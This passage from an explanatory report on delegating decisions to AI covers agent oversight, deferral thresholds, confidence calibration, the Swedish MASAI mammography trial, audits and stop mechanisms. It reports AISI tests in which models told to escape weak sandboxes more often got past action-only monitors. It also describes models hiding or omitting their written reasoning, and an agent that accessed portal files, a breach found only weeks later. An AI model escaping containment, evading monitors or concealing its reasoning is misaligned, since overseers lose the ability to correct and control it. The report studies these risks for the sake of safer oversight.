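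On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less. All the models came from one company, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Still, the reversal between tasks means that a company cannot test one agent, or one team on one task, and assume the result will hold elsewhere.

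### Agents are getting harder to oversee

*Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In the Medicare case, monitoring failed and an investigation found the breach almost two months late. AISI argued in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust AI systems with long autonomous tasks.

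In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that monitoring is getting more difficult in some respects. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI system can read it. If an agent writes that it has been blocked from a website and will look for another way in, a monitor can stop the agent before it tries. But the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to.

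AISI also told models to escape from weakly protected test environments. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. They were following instructions, so the test doesn't show whether they would choose to escape on their own. Still, monitors that see only actions may become less reliable as agents improve. AISI says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

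### Where to set the limit

One view is that people should give agents more freedom as their measured reliability rises. Anthropic's researchers found that agents could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, and argued that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, without having to approve every action. This view is attractive because it bases autonomy on evidence, as the case for driverless taxis does.

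Showing that an agent is safe enough to act on its own takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that it causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a company would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without serious harm. Those tasks would have to resemble the ones the agent will face later, and the company might have to start again with a new model. Collecting this much evidence is realistic for routine coding, where tests can show whether a program works, but much less realistic for open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

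Others would require human approval for consequential actions, however good an agent's record looks. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask about four of them, few enough for a person to consider properly. But someone or something has to identify those four. A rule requiring approval for deleting files or spending money is easy to write, but the Medicare agent was looking up statistics, a task that would not have seemed to need approval. Restricting an agent's access, for instance by running it in an isolated environment, avoids some of this difficulty but also limits what the agent can do.

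Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. The weakness in the Australian portal existed before the agent found it, and a human intruder could have used it too. A more secure website would have protected the files from either, whether or not OpenAI was monitoring the agent.

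Resilience cannot replace limits on agents, because it takes years to build and some damage is permanent. Human approval works better when there are few requests, so agents must be reliable enough to handle the rest without it. The most defensible arrangement at present is therefore to let agents with restricted access take reversible actions under automated checks, and to require a person's approval for irreversible ones. Outsiders also need to hear quickly when these safeguards fail. OpenAI took four weeks to send an email about a breach it had already recorded, so a reporting deadline would be a sensible part of the AI safety legislation that Australia's government plans for 2027.

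## How can an organisation choose which decisions to hand over?

A bank or hospital can't simply copy the arrangement for AI agents, under which people approve only the irreversible actions, because many of its decisions are only partly reversible. A lender can reconsider a refused loan, for example, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. The organisation has to work out which kinds of decision suit software, and then which individual cases the software should pass to a person.

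It helps to define each decision narrowly, because a program can be reliable at one task and poor at another. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested software that reads police accounts of road crashes and flags facts such as whether an animal was involved. For six of the 16 facts, the software met the target of 90% correct flags with no human review, but for wrong-way driving, people had to check 72.2% of the flags. Averages can hide such differences. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, describes a model that was 92.7% accurate across all the tasks tested but only 31.9% accurate at reconciling accounts.

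### Features that favour delegation

A decision suits a machine when the organisation can measure errors, the errors are small and reversible, results come back quickly, conditions are stable, and nobody has a claim to a personal hearing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists similar criteria, including how serious a failure would be and how easily someone can verify the work. People don't have to trust whoever did the work if they can easily check it, as with a formal mathematical proof. When checking is hard, as with open-ended research, they need either a trustworthy machine or expensive oversight.

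| Decision | Can the organisation measure errors? | Can it undo them? | When do results arrive? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | Yes, from complaints and confirmed fraud | Usually | Minutes to weeks | Software decides, and customers can object quickly |
| Emergency braking | Yes, from crash records | No | Seconds | Software decides, on the kinds of road where it has a good record |
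| Refusing a loan | Only partly, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid | Sometimes | Months or years | Software may approve, but a person decides on refusals |
| Stopping a family's benefits | Partly, from appeals | The money, but not the hardship | Weeks or months | A person decides after hearing from the family |

Few decisions have every feature that makes them suitable for handing over, and adding up points for each feature would give silly answers. Emergency braking would score badly because its errors can kill, yet software should do it, since a person asked for approval would answer too late. An organisation should compare letting the machine decide with what would happen if it did not.

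If a decision lacks a feature that would make it suitable to hand over, an organisation can often add it. It can make an action reversible by delaying it, for instance by holding a suspicious transfer for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. If results take years, as with mortgages, a lender can start with small, short loans. If conditions change quickly, the organisation can let the machine's authority expire every few months unless someone renews it.

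When people have a claim to a hearing, an organisation can let software approve the clear cases and have a person hear the rest before refusing anyone. Most applicants then get a fast answer. But the person may treat the software's failure to approve as a reason to refuse. A mistaken approval can also harm the applicant, as happened to Dutch parents when the tax office demanded repayment.

An organisation has no good substitute for measuring errors. If it cannot tell whether its software is right, it should leave the decision with people until it can, unless people are known to make it very badly.

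### When to pass a case to a person

Even a type of decision that suits software will include cases the software should not settle. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system, such as one that reads printed characters, should decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, the system declines if the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where the penalty for declining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the system should answer only if its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct.

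Chow's rule puts a fixed price on rejection. More recent methods, known as "learning to defer", allow for the fact that the person who receives the case may also get it wrong. The machine should decide when:

(1 − p_machine) × L ≤ c + (1 − p_human) × L

Here p is the chance of being right, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of a review. The left side is the expected loss if the machine decides, and the right side is the expected cost of sending the case to a person. Dividing by L and rearranging gives a simpler version:

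p_machine ≥ p_human − c / L

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. The machine may decide when its probability of being right is at least 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, where 0.02 is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. At 90%, the machine's expected loss would be $100, while review would cost $70, made up of the $20 fee and an expected loss of $50 from the reviewer's errors.

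Even if an error costs $100,000, the threshold rises only to 94.98%, because it can never exceed the reviewer's own accuracy. Serious consequences therefore justify paying for review only when the reviewer is more likely than the machine to be right.

The reviewer's accuracy should be estimated for the case in question. If a scan is so blurred that doctors read others like it correctly only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 78%. If the reviewer can find out the deciding fact with a phone call, the threshold may rise to 97%. Learning-to-defer methods estimate these differences from past cases that both the machine and people have judged, but many organisations have no such records. The estimates also need to reflect the accuracy of real reviewers working through a queue, who miss more than an expert with plenty of time would.

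Two kinds of error may also have very different costs. Suppose missing a fraudulent payment costs a bank $500, blocking a good one costs $20, and a review costs $2 and is always right. If q is the chance of fraud, the expected cost in dollars is 500q for allowing the payment and 20(1 − q) for blocking it. The software should decide alone when either figure is no more than the $2 cost of a review, so it should allow the payment when q is 0.4% or less and block it when q is 90% or more. Staff should review everything in between.

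That may be far more than they can handle. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) looks for the best pair of thresholds for a fixed amount of review, also assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. The bank can get a similar effect by treating each review as if it cost more. At $5 a review, the software would allow payments up to 1% and block those at 75% or above.

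### False confidence

The rule fails if the machine's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Suppose software reports 95% confidence on cases where it is right only 80% of the time. In the $1,000 example, it would keep those cases because the expected loss appears to be $50 each, less than the $70 cost of review. The actual expected loss is $200. Nobody notices the error because no person reviews those cases.

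Chow assumed that the system knows the exact probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they are usually unknown, and cites later work showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Estimates from today's AI models can be very far off. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues asked 16 AI systems to audit medical records and state their confidence in each answer. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, but were right only about 71% of the time overall.

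An organisation should therefore test the machine's confidence before relying on it. It can collect past cases where the software reported about 93% confidence and count how many it got right. Testing 400 cases gives a result accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the software was right only 88% of the time, the organisation can raise the cut-off until the cases above it are reliable enough. It only needs to know whether each case falls above or below the threshold, not the exact probability. But it has to repeat the test when conditions change, and it may never have enough examples of a rare decision to test.

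### How much review is left

A machine saves labour only if people don't have to check most of its work, and accuracy is a poor guide to whether they do. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, the systems answered 750 questions, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which a clinician would review the answer, and tested the thresholds on the other half.

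On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. But to reach 76% accuracy with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better indicator of whether it was right. On the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time.

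These percentages are uncertain because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and no clinician actually reviewed anything. GPT-5.4 would have missed the target if reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 could have met it with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time. The amount of review needed also depends on which confidence levels a system uses. Of two other systems with identical accuracy, the one with more informative confidence scores needed nearly twice as much review.

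A target of 76% also allows almost one wrong answer in four. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of cases, whichever system was used. An organisation that wanted 85% would save very little by using any of them, so on this evidence the task is a poor one to delegate, even though several systems "qualified".

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Breast cancer screening is a much better test, because researchers have tried delegation on real patients and followed them for two years. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

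Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 or more.

The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) and, for cancers found between screenings, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

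| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms. Nobody measured the time saved, but in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 readings an hour.

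The main question was whether reading most mammograms only once would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 cancers found between screenings per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more such cancers, and the whole interval falls below that limit, so the AI method passed. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", slightly overstates the result, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

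The 76 extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Most of them probably would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment, because the number of cancers found between screenings fell by only 11. The next screening would presumably have caught some of them. Others may never have done any harm, so treating them would hurt women without helping them. Such harmless cancers are especially likely among the 23 extra "in situ" cancers, which had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

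The AI sorted the mammograms well. Among the first 40,000 women in its group, about 7% of mammograms scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers. The 30,464 mammograms scoring 1 to 7 contained six cancers. Lång and colleagues also hoped that knowing the score would make radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on the rest. People tend to miss rare targets, but cancers were less rare among the high-risk mammograms, where one in 14 showed a cancer.

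People kept most of the authority. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided whom to recall, discussing difficult cases in a meeting. The software's only autonomous decision was whether a mammogram got a second reading. The trial took place at a single reading centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, so a hospital with newer staff might not get the same results.

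A Spanish trial of 31,301 women delegated more to AI. It compared standard reading with a system in which no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The abstract reproduced by cancer.fr reports 63.6% less work and 15.2% more cancers found, but also 14.8% more recalls, an increase too large to meet the trial's standard. A health service short of radiologists might accept that increase, but a manager looking only at workload would overlook the women recalled unnecessarily, who might object.

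### Trial runs and staged release

An organisation that stops approving each case needs other safeguards. A fault does the least harm if it is found before the machine's decisions take effect. The organisation can look for faults by running the machine alongside the existing process without letting it change anything, as CMS did with a copy of its trigger. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a study that came close to this. Human readers made their usual decisions without seeing the AI's opinion. If only the AI favoured a recall, senior readers looked again, and a researcher timed them with a stopwatch. These timings give a measured figure for the cost of review, c, which organisations otherwise tend to guess.

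A trial run means paying for the machine and the people at once, and it doesn't show how staff will behave once they can see the machine's answers. It also works poorly for AI agents, because in real use a person might step in halfway and change everything the agent does afterwards.

The next step is to release the system to a few cases at a time. In the MASAI trial, the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. Setting this threshold beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away. But staged release delays the benefits for everyone else, and it can miss rare harms. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000.

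### Limits, audits and logs

Fixed limits restrict what the software can do, whatever confidence it assigns to a decision, for example by capping the size of a payment or the number of accounts it can close in an hour. A limit must be able to block the action, which Knight Capital's could not. Limits also stop legitimate business on busy days, and they cover only the dangers that someone thought of. Robodebt, for example, did its damage through debts that would each have looked ordinary.

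Random audits can find problems that nobody expected if they include enough of both the cases the machine accepted and those it rejected. If a lender's software approves 9,000 applications a month and refuses 1,000, a random sample of 300 will include only about 30 refusals. If one refusal in ten is wrong, the auditors will find about three wrong refusals. Sampling 150 from each group would raise that to about 15. The auditors should reach their own verdict before they see the machine's, or they may just agree with it.

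*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food assistance programme, shows the value of also reviewing cases the AI did not flag. When the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, instead of the 80% first assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review.

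At $20 a case, 300 audits cost $6,000 a month. They can show that the software misread a payslip, but not whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The lender would need its own version of the collider's zero-bias sample to learn that. A sample of 300 also has only a 3% chance of including a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

If logs record the facts the software had, its version, its confidence and the threshold in force, investigators can use them to reconstruct what happened. But logs take up storage, hold personal data that someone could steal, and help only when someone reads them. Wang and colleagues had an AI system study 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

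### Owners, appeals and stopping

Each delegated decision needs a named owner who can change the rule or withdraw the machine's authority, because an owner without the power to stop the system would only be there to take the blame. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends a register of what the team has delegated, how much autonomy the AI has, why, and how well it has performed. It warns that pressure for productivity leads teams to delegate more, so taking work back from a machine should be routine and carry no stigma. The register takes time to maintain.

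The owner should also have to retest the system when it changes, even if the change is a new model that the supplier calls an improvement. Chatrath and colleagues tie each result to a particular model, set of tools and kind of case.

An appeal should go to a person who can see the whole file and change the result. Good appeals are expensive and help only the people who make them, so the organisation should count successful appeals by reason and correct the same mistake for people who never appealed. If 40 people win because the software misread the same form, the owner has to find everyone else who filled it in.

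Finally, staff need a way to stop the machine, and they need to practise using it. They should use a drill to settle who can give the order, what happens to unfinished cases and who does the work in the meantime. In MASAI, when the software failed to score a mammogram, the mammogram went through standard reading. This happened 306 times among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

That kind of fallback requires enough trained people, who must be paid even while the machine is working. A payment network could never employ enough of them, so it needs a simpler automatic rule to fall back on, such as allowing only small purchases. Stopping can also do harm, as trading halts have shown. Restoring an earlier state does not always help either. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, while in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent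 would have followed again.
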